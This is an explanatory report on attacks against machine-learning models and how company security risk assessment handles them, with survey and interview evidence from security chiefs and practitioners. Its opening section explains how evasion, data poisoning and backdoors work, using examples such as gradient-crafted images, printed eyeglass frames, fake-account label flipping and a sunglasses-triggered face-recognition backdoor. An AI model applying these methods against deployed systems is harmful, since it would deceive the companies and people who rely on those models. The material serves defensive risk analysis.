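# Attacks on machine-learning models in company security risk assessment

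## What model-level attacks are and how companies assess security risk

A machine-learning model is a program that learns its behavior from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Companies use such models to filter email, recognize faces, screen payments and sort customer complaints. A model-level attack makes a model fail by manipulating the inputs it judges or the data it learns from. The attacker doesn't need to break into a computer, steal a password or find a bug in the surrounding software. Such attacks predate the current wave of AI. Spammers have been trying to get past automatic filters for decades, as Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023) note in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, their report on a workshop of security specialists, machine-learning researchers and lawyers.

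Companies manage security risk by keeping a list of risks, scoring each one, assigning it to someone, and spending money where the score seems to justify it. This routine developed around software flaws and intruders, and it is much less clear how well it works for attacks that involve neither.

### Evasion: fooling a finished model

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency that publishes voluntary security guidance, maintains a taxonomy of these attacks. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) wrote the current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, and they sort attacks first by when they happen. An attacker who interferes with training is poisoning the model. An attacker who works on the finished model, through the inputs it receives in daily use, may be attempting evasion. (The taxonomy also covers attacks that extract private information from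 a model, which raise different questions.)

In an evasion attack, the attacker produces adversarial examples, which the NIST glossary defines as modified inputs that make a deployed model misclassify or otherwise misbehave. The change is often too small for a person to notice, but it doesn't have to be.

A simple spam filter might give every word a weight, add up the weights and block any message that scores above 2. A message containing "prize", "claim" and "urgent" might score 2.6. If the spammer appends "invoice", "meeting" and "regards", which are common in ordinary mail and have a weight of −0.3 each, the score drops to 1.7 and the message gets through, though a human reader would still recognize it as spam. Researchers demonstrated adversarial examples against linear spam filters like this in 2004.

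A face check at an office door usually runs on a neural network, where a great many weights act together and nobody can simply read off which pixel to change. The attacker can compute it, however. Szegedy and colleagues, who coined the term "adversarial example", posed the task as a minimization. For an image $x$, find the smallest change $\delta$ that makes the model $f$ give an answer $t$ of the attacker's choosing:

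$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+\delta)=t$$

An attacker who has a copy of the model can calculate its gradient, which shows how strongly, and in which direction, each pixel affects the model's error. One early method changes the image in a single step along the gradient, and later methods take many small steps. Fooling a door camera is harder because the change must still work after printing, at a distance and in bad lighting. Sharif and colleagues made a physical attack work with printed eyeglass frames that let the wearer avoid recognition or pass for another person.

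Outside the laboratory, impostors have used cruder methods, presenting masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people to ID.me, an identity-verification service that several US state agencies used to check benefit claims. Vassilev and colleagues count those attempts as evasion too. Because evasion includes wearing a wig as well as submitting an optimized image, a company that looks only for optimized images will undercount evasion attempts.

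The difficulty of attacking a model depends on the attacker's access to it. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's training data, architecture and parameters. Researchers make this very strong assumption mainly to test how a model performs in the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker may have only query access, meaning they can submit inputs and see the answers. The attack is slower if the system returns only a decision, without a confidence score. Even so, recent black-box techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The attacker can also train a substitute model and craft adversarial examples against it, which often work on the real target too. Gray-box attacks fall in between, for instance when the attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters.

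A spammer can query the filter for free by opening an account with the same mail provider, sending test messages to it, and seeing which ones reach the inbox. An attacker at the door learns only whether it opens and would look suspicious after repeated attempts, but one who buys the same reader can practice at home. CERT/CC, a vulnerability coordination center at Carnegie Mellon University, stated the general rule in a 2020 notice that attackers with more access need less effort.

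### Data poisoning and backdoors: corrupting what a model learns

In data poisoning, the attacker controls part of the training data by inserting or altering records. For example, an online shop might use a model to sort product reviews into genuine and fake. Every week the shop retrains the model on customer feedback, counting a click on "helpful" as a vote for genuine and a click on "report" as a vote for fake. A seller who opens three hundred accounts and clicks "helpful" on invented reviews adds false labels to the next week's training data. Researchers call this label flipping. It requires no knowledge of the model and almost no technical skill, but severely reducing the model's overall accuracy may require many bad records.

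Availability poisoning makes a model unreliable across most inputs, and it doesn't always depend on false labels. In 2008 Nelson and colleagues showed how to poison a spam filter with correctly labeled spam that also contained long runs of words from legitimate mail. The filter learned to treat those words as signs of spam and began blocking legitimate messages. The researchers assumed the attacker knew the training algorithm and data. A company would probably notice such damage because its standard accuracy figures would fall. Targeted poisoning changes the model's answers on only a few chosen inputs, so a seller who just wants one line of invented reviews to get through has a better chance of staying hidden.

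Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult to carry out in practice because the attacker needs some control over training, but they list several documented cases. In 2016, Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's Tay chatbot in less than a day, and at about the same time attackers sent millions of emails to try to poison Gmail's spam filter. Both models kept learning from outsiders' input after release, so a company can check whether its own models learn from anything a stranger can submit.

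A backdoor is behavior that an attacker plants in a model through poisoning and that stays dormant until a trigger appears. NIST calls the trigger a "backdoor pattern", an alteration or insertion in an input that sets off the attacker's chosen behavior. Gu and colleagues built the first such attack, BadNets, in 2017. They added a small patch to some training images and relabeled those images as a target class. The classifier learned to assign any image with the patch to that class. Wenger and colleagues did the same to face recognition, using physical objects such as sunglasses and earrings as triggers.

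Whoever supplies the training photographs for the office door could include pictures of many different people in one style of sunglasses, all labelled with the managing director's name. After the model is trained on them, wearing those sunglasses would open the door. Sharif's printed frames exploit a weakness that training left by accident, but here the attacker planted it deliberately. Backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require the attacker both to influence the training data and to present a trigger later. Tests with ordinary photographs won't reveal the backdoor, and a company that buys a finished model also gets any backdoor its supplier let in.

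Language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, another attack that works entirely through inputs. The attacker's text gets mixed in with the instructions of the company that runs the model and changes what the model does.

### The ordinary security cycle

NIST's guide to risk assessment has four elements: threats, vulnerabilities, impact and likelihood. Quinn, Chua and colleagues (2025) describe the full cycle built on these elements in *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)*, a NIST report on how security staff should pass their findings to the executives who weigh all of a company's risks together, such as lawsuits and floods. The cycle is easiest to follow with an ordinary risk, such as an intrusion into the order database of a company's online shop.

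The shop starts by listing its assets and putting a value on them. An asset can be worth much more than its replacement cost. For example, the theft of a new product's design may cost years of revenue. Companies have persistent trouble keeping the list complete as staff phones, cloud services and connected devices multiply, and they can't assess the risks to assets they don't know they have.

Staff next identify threats. They can consult a catalog such as MITRE's ATT&CK, a public collection of techniques that real intruders have used, or consider what could go wrong with each asset. A threat produces a risk only where it meets a vulnerability, which Quinn and colleagues define as any condition that enables a threat event to occur. Examples include an unpatched program, an easily persuaded employee and a wooden building. For software, automated scanners do much of the searching and quickly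 find missing patches and faulty settings. The result should be a scenario with a cause, a weakness, an asset and a consequence, such as "An intruder exploits the unpatched database server, copies customer records, and the shop loses trade and pays for the cleanup."

The shop next estimates how likely the scenario is and how much harm it would do. It multiplies the two to get its exposure, which it uses to rank the risks. Some companies score risks in bands from low to high, and others try to express them in money. Both methods depend on judgment, which can go wrong. Quinn and colleagues note that people overrate threats they have recently read about, as well as their own ability to cope.

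After ranking the risks, the shop chooses a response. This is usually a control, which is any measure that prevents, detects or limits harm, such as installing the patch, encrypting the records or watching for unusual downloads. The shop could also buy insurance, stop storing the records or accept the risk. It records the choice in its risk register. Each row lists a description of the risk, its likelihood, impact and exposure, the response and its cost, the current status, and the risk owner, who is accountable for keeping the risk within the company's limits.

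Some risk remains after the control is in place, and someone has to accept it. Senior leaders guide that decision by stating a risk appetite, which is the amount and type of risk they will take to reach their goals, and by setting narrower tolerances that staff can measure. For example, the appetite might be that company email works most of the day, and the tolerance might be that no interruption lasts longer than five minutes in core hours. Staff then monitor the risk and repeat the cycle.

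These terms also apply to models. The review classifier is an asset, the dishonest seller is a threat, and weekly retraining on strangers' clicks is a condition that enables a threat event. Participants in the workshop that Musser and colleagues describe took a broadly similar view. They thought existing processes were probably broad enough for many AI vulnerabilities, and that the differences between these and other vulnerabilities didn't justify a separate system. But they expected those differences to complicate matters, and the complications affect the steps where a company relies on outside help, such as scanners, patches and published scores.

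### Four differences from a software flaw

Vendors usually deal with an ordinary software flaw by correcting the code, and customers then install the new version. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) distinguishes a fix, which removes the vulnerable code or retires the system, from a mitigation, which only reduces the impact. Evasion usually has no fix. According to *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), a paper on testing AI systems by attacking them, more than a decade of research on image classifiers has brought little progress on robustness. The best-established defense is adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples during training and teach the model the correct answers to them. It makes attacks harder, but it takes a lot of computation and usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs. Other defenses have often failed under closer testing, including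 thirteen that Tramèr and colleagues got around.

Poisoning is a little easier to remedy, since a company that can find the bad records can delete them and retrain, but finding them is hard. Microsoft dealt with Tay by switching it off. *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020) points out that this may not be an option for a model already inside devices in the field. It is also unclear how a company would check that a repaired model performs as well as the old one and no longer has the weakness.

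*From Firewalls to Frontiers* notes that ordinary security also has unpatchable flaws, which defenders handle by blocking known exploits, making attacks harder and layering protections. The difference between ordinary software and machine-learning models is therefore one of degree, but it changes how the cycle ends. A patch lets a company close an entry in its risk register even if it scored the risk badly. Without a patch, the company has to choose between living with the weakness, surrounding it with mitigations and taking the model out of service, and a bad score leads directly to a bad choice. Musser and colleagues expect developers to leave systems with known weaknesses online more often.

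Scanners also depend on version numbers, which models lack. Public records give each software flaw a tracking number, called a CVE identifier. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) explains that a standard product name and version show which systems the flaw affects. The scanner compares those names and versions with what the company has installed. The shop's review model is a new model every week, and no one else has it. Some companies run locally adjusted copies of one central model on many devices, and an attack that works on one copy may fail on another. Yet adversarial examples often transfer between models that different people trained for the same task. Because nearly all models of a type are susceptible to evasion, a record of that weakness would flag nearly all of them. A record of a particular working input would be out of date almost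 at once, since the input may work on only one model for one week.

A poisoned model file that many companies download is an exception, because it has a name and somebody could list it. Even for such cases, there is little shared vocabulary. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) finds no widely accepted standard for categorizing AI weaknesses and describes existing efforts as incomplete or inconsistent.

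It is also hard to distinguish errors from attacks. Every spam filter lets some spam through, and a message may get past it by design or by luck. Musser and colleagues give the example of a person whose sunglasses defeat face recognition, who may be attacking the system or just shading their eyes. The usual definition of a vulnerability, something that allows a violation of a written or implicit security policy, helps a little. A stranger who gets into an office by wearing printed glasses frames that fool face recognition violates such a policy, while a passer-by who hides from a street camera does not. But many companies have never written down what their models must not do, so they have no standard for judging an incident.

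AI vendors have trouble telling attacks from other model failures when outsiders report flaws to them. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of vendors' disclosure policies, found seven that exclude cases where the "attack" results from expected model behavior. The vendors were firmer about data poisoning, which had an eligibility rate above 80 percent, and least consistent about harmful or invented output. If risk assessors can't tell which failures were attacks, they can't count attacks, so they have to guess the attempt frequency (how often attackers try in a year) when they estimate likelihood.

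The last difference is in impact. A flaw that lets an intruder run code has much the same technical effect on every server, so its severity can be rated from 0 to 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) regardless of who owns the machine. The business loss varies, and companies already estimate it in the ordinary assessment cycle. An attack on a model has hardly any technical effect to rate separately from the business loss. It makes the model give a wrong answer, and the harm depends on how that answer is used. The same software could put the wrong name under a holiday picture in a photo album or let a stranger into a server room.

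### What a useful representation has to achieve

Vassilev and colleagues deliberately leave out of their taxonomy how an organization should decide about building and using AI systems, given the growing variety of attacks and the limits of the defenses. Companies make these decisions using representations, such as a row in a register, a severity score, an identifier or an entry in a catalog of controls. To succeed, a representation of a model-level attack must lead the people who use it to a sensible ranking for the risk, a named owner, and a control that reduces the risk.

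A ranking is sensible if a well-informed person could defend it from what is known about who can reach the model, who can influence its training data, and what its answers decide. It can't be shown to be correct, because no one knows how often these attacks actually happen. A scoring method that gives the photo album and the server-room door the same score does not produce a sensible ranking, even if its arithmetic is careful.

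The owner of a risk has to be able to act on it. For a software flaw, that is usually whoever administers the machine. The choice is harder for a model, because the chief information security officer (CISO), the executive responsible for the security program, may have no say over training data, and the team that trains the model may never have thought of security as its job. Musser and colleagues caution against assigning the risk to the existing security team without giving it additional training and resources, because assessing these weaknesses takes different skills.

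The control must address the specific attack. Encrypting the server behind the face check does not stop an attacker wearing printed eyeglass frames. Requiring a badge as well as a face makes that attack harder without changing the model. The online shop could ignore clicks from accounts less than a month old, which would make the dishonest seller's scheme slower and more expensive. A register row can easily have the right ranking and owner but the wrong control. For example, it may rank the door check high and assign it to the head of building security, but list "install vendor updates" as the response, even though no update removes the weakness.

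## What security chiefs say they worry about and what they fund

The CISO and a few other executives usually decide how a company ranks model-level attacks. Several recent surveys of such people about AI seem to conflict. In *2027 Global Digital Trust Insights* (2026), an annual security survey by the accounting and consulting firm PwC, half of the security leaders listed attacks on AI systems among the threats they were least prepared for, more than listed any other threat. But in a survey summarized in *Governance Maturity Is Strongest Predictor of AI Readiness and Responsible Innovation* (2025), a press release from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, only 10% of respondents chose data poisoning as their top concern. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), the top concern among CISOs was ransomware, which is malware that makes a company's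 files unusable until it pays.

All three results can be true, because the organizers put different questions to different people.

| Survey | Who ran it | Who answered | When | Question | Leading answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PwC | PwC's own research center | 3,934 business and technology leaders in 71 countries; only the security leaders answered this question | May to July 2026 | Which cyber threats are you least prepared to address? | Attacks on AI systems 50%, cloud threats 40%, third-party breaches 34%, ransomware 33% |
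| Cloud Security Alliance | The Alliance; Google paid and helped write the questionnaire | 300 IT and security professionals | Summer 2025 | What is your top security concern about AI? | Data exposure 52%, regulatory compliance 16%, model integrity compromise 12%, data poisoning 10% |
| World Economic Forum | The Forum | 804 people in 92 countries | Published January 2026 | Which cyber risks concern you most for your organization? | CISOs: ransomware, then supply chain disruption. CEOs: fraud and phishing, then AI vulnerabilities |

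### What the respondents were comparing

The Alliance's respondents chose among worries about AI. The published shares add up to 90%, so each person apparently gave one answer, and the results don't separate people who considered data poisoning the second most serious problem from people who had never heard of it. The categories also overlap, since poisoning is one way to compromise a model's integrity. Data poisoning and compromised model integrity together drew 22%, which is more than regulatory compliance but far less than data exposure.

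The Cloud Security Alliance concludes that many organizations are failing to take account of threats specific to AI. However, most of these organizations use models that someone else trained (70% use GPT, 48% use Gemini and 29% use Claude), and data exposure can be a reasonable first priority for a company that rents a chatbot. Such a company may supply no training data for anyone to poison, but its staff can paste customer files into the chat window.

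The World Economic Forum found a similar order when it asked only about generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code). Data leaks came first with 34%, followed by "the advancement of adversarial capabilities" with 29%. The second answer refers to criminals using AI to improve their own attacks, not to adversarial examples. A year earlier the order was reversed, with 47% for adversarial capabilities and 22% for leaks.

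PwC compared AI with other threats, but it asked about readiness rather than worry. A company with tested backups may worry a lot about ransomware and still feel readier for it than for an attack on a recently installed model. So ransomware can be the top worry among the Forum's CISOs and rank fourth on PwC's list without either result being wrong.

Rankings also differed by job title. The Forum's sample included 316 CISOs and 105 CEOs, according to Computer Weekly, and the CEOs ranked AI vulnerabilities second, higher than the CISOs did. CEOs of companies that the Forum classed as highly resilient ranked them first, but this group is small because the sample had only 105 CEOs. Of all respondents, 87% named AI-related vulnerabilities as the fastest-growing cyber risk of 2025, though the fastest-growing risk can still be small.

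PwC's percentages are also easy to misread because each respondent ranked a top five (Markovic, 2026, *Botnets, adversarial attacks and data poisoning top leaders' AI threat list*). If everyone filled all five places, the shares must add up to 500%. The four leading threats account for 157%, and no other threat can exceed ransomware's 33%, so the list must have had at least fifteen entries. On a list of fifteen, the average share would be 33%. Attacks on AI systems, at 50%, are therefore well above what random answers would produce, while ransomware may be close to it.

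The same check gives a less favorable result for a second PwC question, which asked security and risk leaders only about AI threats. The top answers were compromise by autonomous botnets (53%), adversarial attacks (52%) and data poisoning (52%). If respondents again gave five answers each, the list must have had at least ten entries. With exactly ten, the average would be 50%, so respondents would have chosen data poisoning barely more often than the average entry. With twenty, the average would be 25%, and 52% would be about double that.

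Another problem with the second question is that PwC presents these three answers as "AI-enabled attacks", a term that ordinarily means attacks criminals carry out with the help of AI. The botnets fit that description. Adversarial attacks and data poisoning are attacks on AI, and an attacker can do both without using any AI, as the seller with three hundred fake accounts does. Markovic correctly describes adversarial attacks as subtle changes to what a system sees, but respondents might have taken the term to mean any attack by an adversary if they saw it without that explanation, and that would cover the whole field of security. The 52% may therefore include respondents who were worried about skilled hackers in general, not evasion.

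In the survey, 52% put adversarial AI attacks somewhere in a top five that contained only AI threats, but Muncaster (2026) wrote in the news article *AI Threats Top Cybersecurity Preparedness Gap, PwC Finds* that 52% considered them the biggest preparedness gap. In the previous edition of PwC's survey, *2026 Global Digital Trust Insights*, roughly a third of leaders ranked cloud attacks in their top three. The new figure is 40%, but it counts top-five rankings, which give a threat more chances to appear, so the two numbers can't show that worry has grown.

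### Have a quarter of organizations suffered data poisoning?

In *The state of information security report 2025*, Muncaster (2025) reported that 26% of organizations had experienced AI data poisoning in the past 12 months. The polling firm Censuswide surveyed 3,001 people working in information security, 2,000 in the UK and 1,001 in the US, for ISMS.online, a compliance software company now called IO. Censuswide asked which kinds of security incident, if any, their business had suffered in those 12 months, and respondents could evidently choose more than one.

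If the figure were right, companies would have an annual frequency for data poisoning that they could enter directly in a risk register. The figure would also make poisoning more common than ransomware, which 19% reported, and nearly as common as phishing, which 30% reported.

Respondents usually have good evidence of ransomware, because the attacker leaves a note asking for money. To know about a poisoning attack, a company must find the bad records or notice a change in the model's answers, and then trace the change to someone who meant to cause it. A dormant backdoor causes no change to notice. The respondent would also need to hear about the attack from the people who run the model, who may work in a different department. A few organizations might know because a supplier told them, but it is hard to see how a quarter of them could know, especially as the sample included businesses with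 fewer than 50 employees, many of which presumably train no models.

Some respondents may have counted incidents that weren't data poisoning, such as a chatbot giving strange answers, corrupted records in an ordinary database, or a suspicious upload that was blocked. The publicity defined the term properly, but only after respondents had answered. Sims, in *One-in-four organisations falling victim to AI data poisoning*, relays IO's description of hackers corrupting training data to plant backdoors or sabotage performance. Elsewhere, the questionnaire listed data poisoning among "AI-driven threats" with AI-generated phishing and deepfakes, mixing attacks on AI with attacks by AI. The same mixture complicates PwC's list.

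A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Let $\pi$ be the true share of organizations that suffered poisoning and $f$ the share of unaffected organizations whose respondent ticked the box anyway. If every affected organization answers correctly, the survey will record

$$p = \pi + (1-\pi)f$$

If only 1% of respondents had really suffered poisoning and a quarter of the rest misunderstood the question, the survey would record $0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.25$, or about 26%. If only 5% misunderstood it, a recorded 26% would mean a true share of about 22%. Nobody has measured the rate of misunderstanding, so the survey is compatible with poisoning being very rare or very common. The survey can also undercount poisoning. For example, a shop that discovers fake accounts voting on its reviews will probably record the incident as fraud, even though the votes were also training data.

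Other answers in the same survey suggest that $f$ was not small. Only 29% of respondents said they had received no fine for a data breach or a violation of data protection rules in the past year. That would mean more than 2,100 fined organizations in the sample, about 900 of them fined more than £250,000, which doesn't fit with how seldom regulators announce such penalties. And 86% said they felt prepared to detect, defend against and recover from data poisoning, though few people who study the attack would share that confidence. The 26% is best treated as the share of respondents who recognized the phrase and thought it applied to something that had happened at work, not as a likelihood for a company to enter in its risk register.

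### What companies buy and what they have in place

Security budgets are growing, partly because of AI. In PwC's survey, 84% of security and finance leaders expected an increase, and 58% of security leaders counted AI among their top budget priorities. Some of that money buys AI for defenders, who most often want it for detecting threats, fraud and phishing. For protecting AI itself, Muncaster's article on the PwC survey lists responsible AI governance (42%), platform hardening (38%) and supply chain security (35%) as the leading priorities. Supply chain security could include checking a purchased model for backdoors. Platform hardening usually means securing the servers and software around the model, not the model itself.

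When PwC asked what was shaping spending for the coming year, 51% named data protection and trust, just ahead of defending against AI-enabled attacks (46%) and securing AI and autonomous agents (45%). The data protection measures that PwC names are mainly meant to prevent leaks. About half of organizations have fully implemented data classification, which labels records by sensitivity, and a similar share have data loss prevention, which stops sensitive records from leaving. These measures are not designed to catch poisoned data such as a fake review, which comes from outside the company and is not sensitive.

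BCG's *Cybersecurity Budgets Are Growing Fast. AI Threats Are Growing Faster* (2026) reports a March 2026 survey of 302 CISOs by BCG, a consulting firm, and GLG, which connects companies with paid experts. Security spending grew by 12% in 2025, when CISOs had expected 7%. CISOs most often planned to spend more on cloud and container security (69%) and data security (65%). BCG asked about more than twenty product categories, including firewalls, backup and mobile devices, but none was for protecting models.

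BCG also asked which of ten AI-specific controls each organization was applying. Forty-one percent used formal AI governance processes, 23% monitored and logged AI agents, and 16% used prompt injection detection. The median organization had implemented one control. These percentages are imprecise because only 70 people answered the question, and 16% is about eleven organizations.

Prompt injection detection is the only one of the ten controls aimed at a model-level attack. The list omits screening training data, testing models against adversarial examples and looking for backdoors, although BCG says that CISOs now need controls for models and training data. Respondents could report that criminals had used AI for social engineering, malware or fraud, or that employees had leaked data to AI tools, but the list of threats had no option for evasion or poisoning. BCG is probably right that most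 companies have "minimal AI-specific security controls", but the survey doesn't show whether their defenses against evasion and poisoning are weaker still.

BCG also reports that organizations with more AI controls suffered significant harm less often. Depending on the type of threat, 18% to 29% of those with seven or more active controls reported such harm, compared with 30% to 46% of those with three or fewer. The groups had only 18 and 26 organizations, so a handful of different answers would erase much of the gap. Organizations that can run seven AI controls probably also have larger security teams and better habits in general.

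Lenny Zeltser and Sounil Yu, two security specialists, asked more than 300 professionals how their organizations protect AI. *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report* (Zeltser, 2026) reports that respondents relied most on general-purpose security tools and processes they already had, followed by features built into AI and cloud products, then controls developed in-house, and lastly products made specifically for AI security. The SANS Institute (2026), a security training organization, had publicized the survey with an open call, so the respondents chose to take part and are probably more interested in AI security than their peers. Other organizations therefore probably also rely mainly on the tools and processes they already had.

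Relying on existing security tools is partly a mistake, depending on the attack. Ordinary access controls can limit who is able to alter a training set, and limits on new accounts can slow an attacker who needs many of them. But these tools don't test whether a model gives wrong answers, and most will register an adversarial image as a normal file from a normal user. Zeltser advises readers to check whether each existing tool covers their AI assets before looking for a new one. This check is worthwhile because companies that say they use their existing tools may have chosen to do so deliberately or may never have considered the question.

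Zeltser and Yu found one clear mismatch between what respondents worried about and what they protected. Respondents' most common top worries were the data flowing through AI agents while they work, such as prompts and retrieved documents, and the credentials with which agents act. Both were among the assets least likely to have dedicated controls. The working data is also where an attacker would insert a prompt injection. Hardly anyone worried about AI-generated code, the AI asset that organizations most often had.

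Part of the difficulty is that organizations disagree on who is responsible. In PwC's survey, 29% of CEOs and security and risk leaders said that the technology function was accountable for AI governance and risk, 26% named a dedicated AI leader or team, and 17% named the CISO. Zeltser's respondents named the CISO or central security leadership most often, though at fewer than half of the organizations, and one in eight said that their organization hadn't settled the matter. The Cloud Security Alliance found that security teams led the protection of AI at 53% of organizations. Some of the variation comes from the wording, since "AI risk" is broader than "AI security decisions", and security professionals are also more likely to think of their own department. Zeltser reports that respondents whose organizations had not assigned accountability were about twice as likely to have no dedicated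 AI control as those whose CISO was accountable. The group was small, but the pattern is what one would expect if no one is responsible for putting controls in place.

### How security chiefs set priorities

Interviews are better than surveys at showing how worries affect what companies fund. For *Identifying How Firms Manage Cybersecurity Investment*, Moore, Dynes and Chang (2015) interviewed 40 executives, mostly CISOs, who came mainly from large American firms and public bodies. IBM sponsored the study and recruited most of the participants. The interviews took place between February and October 2015 (My TechDecisions), long before most companies thought about attacks on models. Still, few other studies examine the funding decision so closely.

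At the end of each interview, the researchers asked the executives to rank their three main ways of setting priorities. Industry best practices and formal frameworks ranked highest. Frameworks are structured lists of controls or risks, such as NIST's, that a company can compare itself against. Past attacks on the executive's own firm came third, and quantitative measures such as return on investment came fourth. Most executives who chose quantitative measures made them their third choice. Gut feeling and copying peers were near the bottom, though executives might also be least willing to give these answers.

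Risk calculations played a small part. One CISO explained that he did not want to tell the board there was a 20% chance of a $20 million breach in five years. That works out to an expected loss of $4 million over the period, but he thought the calculation wouldn't persuade executives. Another called return on investment in security "a fallacy", because security is a cost of doing business. A retail CISO could put a value on stolen credit-card records, because the fines and cleanup costs were roughly known, but he didn't attempt it for encryption. By his reasoning, a poisoned review classifier would be a poor candidate for calculation, because neither the frequency nor the cost of such an attack is known even roughly.

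One CISO in the study noticed that his organization often ignored the ten highest risks in its framework and worked on the eleventh, because his team thought it was the most important. He began to wonder why they put so much effort into the framework. Moore and colleagues took this as a sign that frameworks may be used to support beliefs about risk that people already hold. If so, attention to a model-level attack may depend more on whether someone involved in the decision already understands it than on its score.

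Frameworks have more influence on the later step of buying products. In the same study, 85% of CISOs said they had all the information they needed to choose a control. Their confidence came from starting with a gap identified by the framework, looking for products to fill it, and comparing them, often in a trial. One CISO following this process ignored ten sales calls a day. This is a sensible way to resist salespeople, but it also means that CISOs don't look for products to address threats the framework omits. Fewer than half of the CISOs gave an unqualified yes when asked whether they had enough information about threats, and those who said no worried mainly about what they might be missing.

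Ruth, Rivera and colleagues (2025), in *Perfect is the Enemy of Good*, found much the same habits eight years later. They interviewed 16 current or former American CISOs between June and September 2023. Twelve used a risk register or a similar assessment, and nine used a formal maturity model, which grades how complete a company's controls are against a recommended set. The CISOs filled in the registers using incidents, audits and conversations with peers, and the scoring was subjective. They wanted to measure risk quantitatively but hadn't managed to.

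Participants had more success getting money when they pointed to gaps in the maturity model than when they discussed the risk register. A gap against a list that NIST publishes is easy to explain to a director and has NIST's authority behind it, while a register entry has only the CISO's. CISOs also told the researchers they were wary of raising false alarms. Some led with compliance instead, because executives can't easily argue with a legal requirement. At one regulated company, senior leaders funded compliance and contractual obligations first, and risk management got what was left.

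The threats the CISOs named most often were familiar. Thirteen brought up account takeover and social engineering, eleven software vulnerabilities and eleven data breaches, followed by supply chain flaws, ransomware and misconfiguration. No model-level attack appears among the threats the researchers tabulated. These answers date from the summer of 2023, so it would be unfair to judge today's CISOs by them, but the older threats remain and still take up the same staff's time.

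Boards usually can't check what the CISO tells them. Da Silva studied the CISO's role in a doctoral thesis, interviewing 15 CISOs and six senior leaders across 18 UK-based organizations. According to Ruth and colleagues, related work by Da Silva and Rikke Bjerg Jensen compared the CISO to a soothsayer who interprets danger for an audience without expertise. *Inexpert Supervision*, a field study of boards, found that some relied on the CISO to teach them how to oversee the CISO. Most of the study's expert participants said that non-expert directors often asked superficial questions, or reactive ones such as "Could that happen to us?" after an incident in the news.

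Of the executives whom Moore and colleagues interviewed, 88% said that their budgets had grown, and many attributed their generous funding to recent breaches, especially the one at the health insurer Anthem. One said that he had never had a funding request refused and credited the hype. Publicity about breaches seems to increase overall budgets, but executives use the framework to decide where most of the money goes. A CISO who got extra funds after the Anthem breach would spend them on gaps already on the list.

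So the online shop's CISO might get a larger budget because of a story about poisoned training data, yet still have no check on the clicks that retrain the review classifier every week, unless someone adds that check to the shop's list of controls. Some of the firms that Moore and colleagues visited wrote their own frameworks, combining standard ones with their own view of their assets and threats. The researchers thought these firms probably understood their risks better than the average framework user. Such a firm can add a check on training data right away, while most others will wait until the standard they follow includes one.

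## What interviews and questionnaires found in companies that build models

Checking training data is usually the job of the data scientists and engineers who build the model, not the CISO. Since 2020, several research groups have asked these people about model-level attacks. Most of the studies are small and predate today's AI agents, so their percentages are mainly of historical interest. The reasons people gave for having no defenses are more useful, because they show where likelihood estimates come from and whether anyone acts on them.

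### Companies feared poisoning more than evasion

Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and seven colleagues at Microsoft interviewed 28 organizations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, published in 2020. Eighteen had more than 1,000 employees, and ten worked in cybersecurity. At each, the researchers spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security, who were sometimes the same person.

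The interviewees were shown a list of eleven attacks and asked which one would affect their organization the most. Ten chose poisoning and four chose backdoors, which were listed separately, so about half of the answers concerned corrupted training. Thirteen chose attacks that copy the model or extract private data from it. Two chose adversarial examples, and nobody chose adversarial examples in the physical world, such as printed eyeglass frames. The answers add up to 29, although there were only 28 organizations and each could pick only one attack.

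The interviewees were asked about impact, so a company can't use this ranking to estimate likelihood. The answers also depended on which stories people had heard. Kumar and colleagues suspect that Microsoft's Tay chatbot made poisoning memorable, and one financial firm said it feared inappropriate recommendations like Tay's. Physical attacks may have ranked low because the interviewees' organizations didn't make things like cars or drones. Only five of the 28 had a working knowledge of the attacks they were ranking.

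Although the organizations were concerned about attacks on their models, only six, all large companies or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst, who mainly faced targeted phishing and malware, called such attacks "futuristic". Of the 25 organizations that gave a clear answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their models.

### What practitioners had seen

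*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) reports an anonymous questionnaire that asked practitioners whether anyone had circumvented their AI systems. Of the 139 who replied, most of them engineers, researchers and data scientists, 24 (17%) said yes.

The questionnaire then asked for a short description, and only five of the 24 people described model-level attacks, some of them doubtful. Six described data breaches, four described ordinary attacks, such as intruders using the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency, and nine gave no usable detail. Two of the three evasion reports involved self-driving vehicles that had misread images, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. The third involved job seekers who spammed a system to work out the best strategy for their search. One of the two poisoning reports was vague.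 In the other, a partner company's employees who labeled training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work.

Two of 139 people (1.4%) reported poisoning, compared with 26% of organizations in the Censuswide survey for ISMS.online. Even if all nine unusable answers concealed poisoning, the share would be only 8%. The samples differ in many ways, but much of the gap probably exists because respondents were asked to describe what happened, which let the researchers set aside incidents that weren't poisoning. Another respondent reported something like poisoning in a later answer, then explained that a badly configured filter had caused it. Respondents couldn't report attacks that nobody had noticed, so the true rate could be higher.

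### How a low likelihood estimate leads to few defenses

Grosse and colleagues also asked respondents how likely they were to suffer an attack on their AI systems in the next 12 months. About half (49.6%) answered low or very low, and 17.2% answered high or very high. Respondents then reported which protective measures their organization had in place, such as documentation, fail-safe plans and incident response. The number of measures ranged from zero to seven.

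The researchers used ordinal regression, a method for outcomes that come in ordered steps, to test what predicted this count. Respondents reported more measures if they had experienced a circumvention (p = 0.012), if they thought an attack was likely (p = 0.013), or if their organization had more experience with AI (p = 0.004). Organization size made no significant difference. A p-value is the probability of finding an association at least this strong if none exists, and it doesn't measure how large the effect is.

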